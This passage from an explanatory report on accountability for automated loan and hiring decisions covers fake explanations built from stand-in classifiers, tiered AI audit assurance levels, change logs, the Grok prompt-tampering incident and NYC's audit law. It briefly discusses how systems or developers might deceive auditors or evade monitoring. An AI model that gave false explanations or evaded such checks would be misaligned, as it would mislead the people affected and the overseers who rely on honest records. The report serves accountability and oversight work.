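A fourth bank uses a large neural network to decide on loan applications. An outside firm checks 20,000 loans that the network approved and finds that 4% of the borrowers defaulted, with a margin of error of less than 0.3 percentage points. The bank now has good evidence of its default rate, but nobody can tell a florist why the network refused her a loan. More test data would narrow the margin of error without explaining the refusal.

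### Can an applicant check an explanation?

A bank can explain every refusal and still not be accountable, because its explanations may be false. Le Merrer and Trédan compare such a bank to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them their shoes are wrong.

A company can do this automatically. It makes the real decision using the forbidden fact, then builds a stand-in classifier that doesn't use that fact but gives this applicant the same result, and explains the stand-in instead of the real classifier. A stand-in is easy to find because, with two possible labels, half of all classifiers that don't use the forbidden fact give a particular applicant the same result. If the real classifier is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, the company can delete the questions about the forbidden fact and keep the branches this applicant would have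 followed.

Suppose the bank tells an owner that it refused her because her firm has traded for less than two years. She can confirm her firm's age, but she cannot see whether the bank lent to equally young firms in the other district. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user can never tell an honest company from one using this method by looking at a single explanation, even if every explanation has to fit the applicant's own facts and the decision.

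Comparing several applications can reveal the deception. If two of them share every permitted fact but receive different decisions, the permitted facts alone cannot explain the decisions. Such a pair always exists if a classifier's decisions depend on a forbidden fact, but it may be hard to find. To measure how hard, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a standard set of 1,000 German bank customers. They then replaced certain facts about a customer with those of another real customer and counted how often the decision changed.

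| Facts replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigner or not | 2.27% | 201 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The last column uses the same formula as for tampering markers. (The paper gives 160 to 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%.)

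Stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose the loan classifier would approve 60% of a set of applicants if their forms gave district A, and 30% of the same people if the forms gave district B. At least 30% of pairs of forms that differ only in district would then get different decisions, and testing 13 pairs would give a 99% chance of finding one that does. But if approval rates differ between the districts only because incomes are lower in B, no pair will reveal the difference, since the classifier doesn't use the district. The test therefore can't detect unequal outcomes unless they result from the use of a forbidden fact.

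An applicant normally has only one application and one explanation, and a company can limit or block repeated queries. The check is therefore more practical for an authority, or for many applicants who compare their results, than for a single applicant.

### The EU's right to an explanation

In a real case that raised a similar problem, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-203/22, this information suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain.

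The Court ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" should rule out the bouncer's method, because a company that explains a stand-in classifier describes a procedure it did not apply.

The explanation also has to be understandable. The person must be able to see which of her data the company used, and it may be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. For the loan scorecard, a sentence about the missing six months of trading would probably be more useful than the source code.

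An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK could check the explanation only if she had the formula, the value the agency had given each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt these as minimum requirements, but it did require the agency to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had given CK.

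A company that says the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data.

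This arrangement comes closer to accountability than an explanation alone, because a forum with legal powers can examine the evidence behind the explanation. The Court treated explanation mainly as a way for people to give their views on an automated decision and contest it.

The right applies only when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, so the bank might argue that it does not cover a loan application that an officer decided after reading the memo. The GDPR also protects people rather than companies, so a sole trader could use this right but an incorporated firm could not.

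### Can a company be accountable without publishing its rule?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair, so publishing the entire classifier may not be enough to show that its decisions are fair.

Publishing a decision rule is not sufficient, because the published rule may not be the one that decided a particular case. The code that trains a model also reveals little about the rule the model learned from its data, and the published version of a model that changes often may be out of date before anyone reads it. Publication can also do harm, because applicants who know which figures matter can adjust them to look safer than they are, and the data behind a credit decision may be private.

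Kroll and colleagues propose that organisations instead prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that they made every decision under rules announced in advance and applied consistently. The proof has to establish that:

- the same rule decided every case;
- the organisation fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect;
- anyone with the rule and the inputs could reproduce each decision;
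- no interested party controlled any random choices.

The last condition matters for their main example, the US lottery for diversity visas. Publishing the lottery's code would not show that officials had drawn the numbers honestly, because running the code again would produce different winners.

With the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier, the bank could show applicants that one committed classifier decided every case. If the bank also had to prove that its explanation describes that same classifier, it could no longer use the bouncer's method of inventing a new stand-in for each person. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest research into cryptographic protocols for this purpose.

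Kroll and colleagues accept that a bank can apply a bad rule consistently in every case, but note that their methods can also prove some substantive properties, such as that a credit model ignores race. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that such tools cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes on their own, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. The classifier that approves 60 applicants from A and 30 from B would be an example if the gap came from differences in income.

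So accountability requires a forum that can obtain enough information to question the bank, even if the bank never publishes its classifier. Bovens argues that transparency in general may help a forum do its work but does not create one. The same is true of a valid proof sent to nobody in particular, or a description on a website. The forum would also need records of who changed the system, and some way to attach consequences to its judgement.

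### What each level of assurance would justify

Readers of an audit need to know how confident they can be in its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 for audits of the most advanced AI developers. In the loan system, the AALs would apply to the company that developed the memo writer. The example conclusions below paraphrase those given by Brundage and colleagues.

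| Level | Time and access | Example of a justified conclusion | What could still be wrong | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to elicit, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
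| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, documents and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release rule for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data and any part of the company | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, altered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
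| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 can report finding no evidence of a dangerous ability within a stated time, but cannot conclude that the ability is absent. The auditor also accepts most of the company's statements as true at this level. The scheme does not require auditors to verify that the model they examined is the one customers receive until AAL-2. A bank that relied on an AAL-1 report would need other evidence that the report described its memo writer.

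The assurance level depends on an assessment's scope as well as its length. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI was due to last four months, long enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 also covers a company's wider practices, so an assessment confined to part of one model's training would not qualify. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, so that it can't protect its rating by withholding the worst evidence.

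In January, they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon, and called both dates uncertain.

The scheme covers safety and security, including misuse, unintended behaviour and theft of a model. Even an AAL-4 audit would not justify saying that the memos treat both districts alike unless the auditor had tested this. The bank could apply the scheme's idea to its classifier by stating, next to each finding, how long the auditor worked, what the auditor saw and which of the bank's statements nobody checked.

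### Separate tests for one system

Frameworks that list these requirements sometimes define them differently. Akula and Garibay divide trustworthy AI into four areas: accountability and privacy, discrimination and bias, explainability and interpretability, and robustness and performance. They treat assurance as the result of an audit, which may end in a certificate, rather than as a fifth area. This fits the idea that assurance always concerns some claim, which could be about fairness or any other item on the list.

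Their use of "accountability" is further from Bovens's definition. Under it they discuss the quality of data, who may see it and whether an attacker could copy the model. A bank could do well on all of these without anyone having to answer for a refusal. Bovens complains that people use the word for almost any kind of good governance, which makes it hard to establish whether an organisation is accountable. Anyone comparing two certificates should therefore check how each defines its terms before reading the results.

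Laws also impose these requirements separately. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with a public summary. The EU ruling concerns the reasons behind a decision about one person. A company could comply with either without complying with the other.

There is still a case for examining the requirements together. Brundage and colleagues warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a system and wrongly applies it to the whole. This can happen because parts that are safe alone may not be safe in combination.

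Suppose the loan system's classifier approves 50 of 100 applicants from each district and refers another 20 from each to a loan officer. The officer approves 15 of those from A but only 5 from B, because the language model's memos emphasize short trading histories, which are more common in B. The final approval rates are 65% and 55%. An audit of the classifier would find equal treatment, and the classifier's explanations could all be accurate, but neither result would reveal the gap.

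Fixing one problem can also invalidate the evidence about another. If the bank retrains the classifier to close a gap in approval rates, explanations based on the old version may be wrong for the new one, and the bank has to repeat the accuracy tests.

Each requirement can be scored separately even when all four are examined together. A system with full marks for three requirements and none for fairness would average 75%, which might look like a pass. With separate results, the bank and anyone it answers to could see which requirement the system had failed.

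## What records make someone answerable for a change to a model?

Suppose a baker applies for a bank loan in June, is refused, and appeals in September. By then the bank has retrained its classifier and reworded its language model's system prompt. To answer her, the bank must work out which version of the system handled her application and who approved that version. Accountability requires someone who must explain and a forum that can judge the explanation, and neither can do much without a record of the change.

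### What a change record contains

The bank needs an entry for every change to the deployed model, even a change to one sentence of the system prompt. In this example, the change raises the score an applicant needs for approval.

| Entry | Example | What the bank cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and hash | Classifier 2.1, with a hash for each file | Rerun a decision on the exact files that made it |
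| Settings and standing instructions | Approval cut-off goes from 0.60 to 0.65; system prompt stays the same | Notice a change that leaves the weights alone |
| Who proposed it, and why | A credit analyst, to reduce defaults among new firms | Compare the result with the purpose |
| Who approved it | The head of lending, on 1 June | Name the person who has to justify it |
| Tests run | 2,000 past applications, of which 84 lose their approval | Show what the approver knew |
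| Time in force | 3 June, 09:00, to 12 July, 18:00 | Tell which rule applied on a given day |
| Decisions made under it | 1,150 applications, with the inputs and result of each | Find everyone the change affected |

A bank may install a new version on one server after another, so start and end times do not always show which version made a decision. Anthropic's routing bug in 2025 affected only some requests at any moment, so dates alone would not have identified the bad answers. Storing the version and settings with each decision is safer.

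The person who makes a change should not be able to edit its log entry afterwards. An append-only log exposes later edits, but it cannot show a change that nobody entered. The model's operator can keep unrecorded changes from taking effect by having its servers refuse any configuration that doesn't match an approved entry.

### How a missing entry blocks an appeal

A bank refused a baker a loan on 2 June, the day before a new cut-off score was due to take effect. Her score of 0.63 would have got her the loan under the old cut-off. If the bank's change log has exact times, the bank can see that one server began using the new cut-off a day early, and she wins her appeal. If the log entry gives only "June", her refusal looks like the normal result of an approved change.

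Other missing records cause different problems. Without the hash, an investigator who reruns the baker's application and gets 0.58 cannot tell whether the model file or her data has changed. Without the test results, an examiner cannot establish whether the head of lending knew that 4.2% of past applicants would lose their approval. Without the approver's name, the baker may prove the error but find nobody who has to explain it. Without a list of decisions, the bank can correct her case but cannot find the other applicants it wrongly refused that day.

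### The change to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users' posts on the social network X. On Wednesday, 14 May 2025, it began to bring up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the claim. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives a similar example from a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

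Users noticed quickly because the replies were public. The bank's memos go to one loan officer at a time, so a similar edit to its system prompt could go unnoticed for much longer.

The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. According to Platformer, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted a statement late on Thursday. The company blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the Grok response bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's internal policies and core values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the company had reversed the change, and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process for prompt changes.

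xAI made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change (IT-Online quotes this part of the statement).
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

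The statement gives less detail than the entries in the table. It identifies the component, an approximate start time and the lack of approval, but does not quote the instruction, give an end time, count the affected replies or explain how anyone got around the review. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* also called it imprecise about the culprit and the technical details. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee, but the company named nobody and mentioned no consequences for the person responsible. The start time could also be off by an hour, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time when California was on daylight time.

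This was xAI's second such explanation in three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved prompt change. So by May the company knew that one person could change the prompt without approval. Whoever was supposed to fix the review process after the first incident is therefore partly responsible for the second, and xAI did not identify that person either.

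Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a change, but they have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Publishing also doesn't stop a company from adopting a bad instruction. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged the toxic answers (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

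### Logs and substantial modifications under the EU's AI Act

xAI chose what to disclose. The AI Act would take some of that choice away from companies whose systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly so that investigators can identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A baker who appealed after nine months might find that the bank had lawfully deleted hers.

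These logs cover the system's operation. The provider must describe its own changes to the system in separate technical documentation, which it keeps for ten years. It also needs written procedures for managing modifications and a statement of which staff are responsible for what. Together, these documents could supply most of the entries in the table.

The system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the bank's first assessment covered quarterly retraining within stated limits, the April retraining would not count as a substantial modification. Using the same classifier to screen job applicants would count, because it changes the classifier's intended purpose.

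None of these duties applies to credit systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers postponed the requirements so that companies would have the technical standards and guidelines first.

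Two limits will remain after 2027. The Act's credit category, like the GDPR, covers people but not incorporated firms. Under the 2024 text, most systems in use before the start date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank with poor change records could claim that its old classifier had never changed significantly, and an examiner would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Approving changes in advance

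The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical software that learns from new data. Makers might leave known faults in place if they had to file a new application for every update, but the approved product could gradually become a different one if they never had to file.

The agency's solution is a *predetermined change control plan*, which the maker submits with its application to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

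1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it covers without a new application for each. The guidance also explains when a change still needs one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding, so makers may propose other approaches.

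The bank's risk committee could adopt the same design, although the bank is not subject to the FDA. A plan might allow retraining every quarter on the latest three years of loans, with the same inputs. The new version could replace the old one only if it correctly classified at least 90% of a fixed set of 5,000 past applications, and if the approval rate in each district was at least 0.8 times the rate in the other. Adding a new input, such as customer reviews, would fall outside the plan and go back to the committee.

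A fixed minimum limits how far a model's accuracy can fall over many updates. If the plan instead allowed each version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the one before, a classifier that started at 92% could fall to 84% after eight updates that all followed the plan.

Advance approval also splits responsibility between the committee, which answers for the limits it set, and the team that retrains the model, which answers for staying within them. An investigator can separate these responsibilities only if every update still gets its own entry with its test results. The EU's definition of a substantial modification could allow a similar arrangement, since it excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment.

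### Does disclosure lead to consequences?

Complete records do not make anyone answerable if nobody acts on them. New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools, Local Law 144, is a test case. Since July 2023, it has required employers to notify candidates and publish a summary of each year's audit. The audit divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio.

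In late 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such tools, and the law lets employers decide whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

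In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. The audits were poor records of change. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but the researchers could not find the date in 86% of audits. Without version numbers, the researchers often could not tell whether a different result in 2024 came from a different tool or different applicants. Some employers had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, version numbers and a ban on overwriting old audits.

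Of the published audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A low ratio does not itself break Local Law 144, but publishing it could help someone sue the employer under other discrimination laws. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year per violation, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. Employers may therefore risk less money by not publishing. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

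Enforcement has depended on complaints, and a candidate who never learns about a tool has little reason to complain. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city's hotline also misrouted 75% of the staff's test calls, so those complaints never reached the agency.

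The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decision-making as one of the targets. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Still, no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026.

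The law has given researchers data they would not otherwise have, but after more than three years it has had few visible consequences for employers. This is probably not due to disclosure alone, because the law also let employers decide for themselves whether it covered them and relied on an agency that missed most of the apparent problems in what it reviewed.

### When several organisations control one system

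Local Law 144 puts every duty on employers, who must obtain and publish audits. But most employers lease their tools from vendors that train and maintain the models. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data and internal workings. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that four companies using tools from the vendor HireVue had apparently published results from the same underlying analyses. A reader could not tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

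The AI Act divides duties among several parties, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. Under the 2024 text, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for that system. The provider must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs, though many free and open-source components are exempt.

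A workable rule for the loan system is that whoever can make a change has to record it and tell the next party:

| Party | What it controls | What it should record | Whom it should tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Weights and training | Versions, hashes, test results | The provider, before release |
| Provider that runs the model | Precision, serving software, routing | The version and settings behind each answer | The bank, before a change and with each answer |
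| Bank | Classifier, cut-off, system prompt, use of the memos | Its own changes and every loan decision | The applicant and the examiner |

Good records may still not show that one party caused the harm. Suppose the provider updates the language model in the same week as the bank rewords its system prompt, and the memos then describe far more firms as "high risk". The bank reruns 200 stored applications with each combination and counts the "high risk" memos:

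| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 24 |
| New model | 22 | 60 |

Either change alone makes little difference, but together they triple the number. The provider can truthfully say that its update was harmless with the old prompt, and the bank can truthfully say that its new prompt was harmless with the old model. This is a form of what political theorists call the problem of many hands.

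The two parties can avoid this dispute by assigning duties in advance. Their contract might require the provider to give 30 days' notice of an update and keep the old version available for 90 days. It might also require the bank to test the new version with its current prompt and repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt. The provider then answers for the result if it gave no notice, and the bank answers for it if it received notice but skipped the test. The rerun also depends on this contract, because the bank can't fill in the top row once the provider has deleted the old model.

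The baker should not have to work out whether the bank or the provider was at fault. The bank refused her and chose the provider, so it should answer to her and settle with the provider afterwards. The examiner may need to look beyond the bank. Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that auditing a whole system may require access to several organisations, since those that deploy AI often rely on other developers' models. Unless the examiner already has legal power over the provider, the bank should secure that access for the examiner in its contract with the provider, including the right to see the provider's change records.
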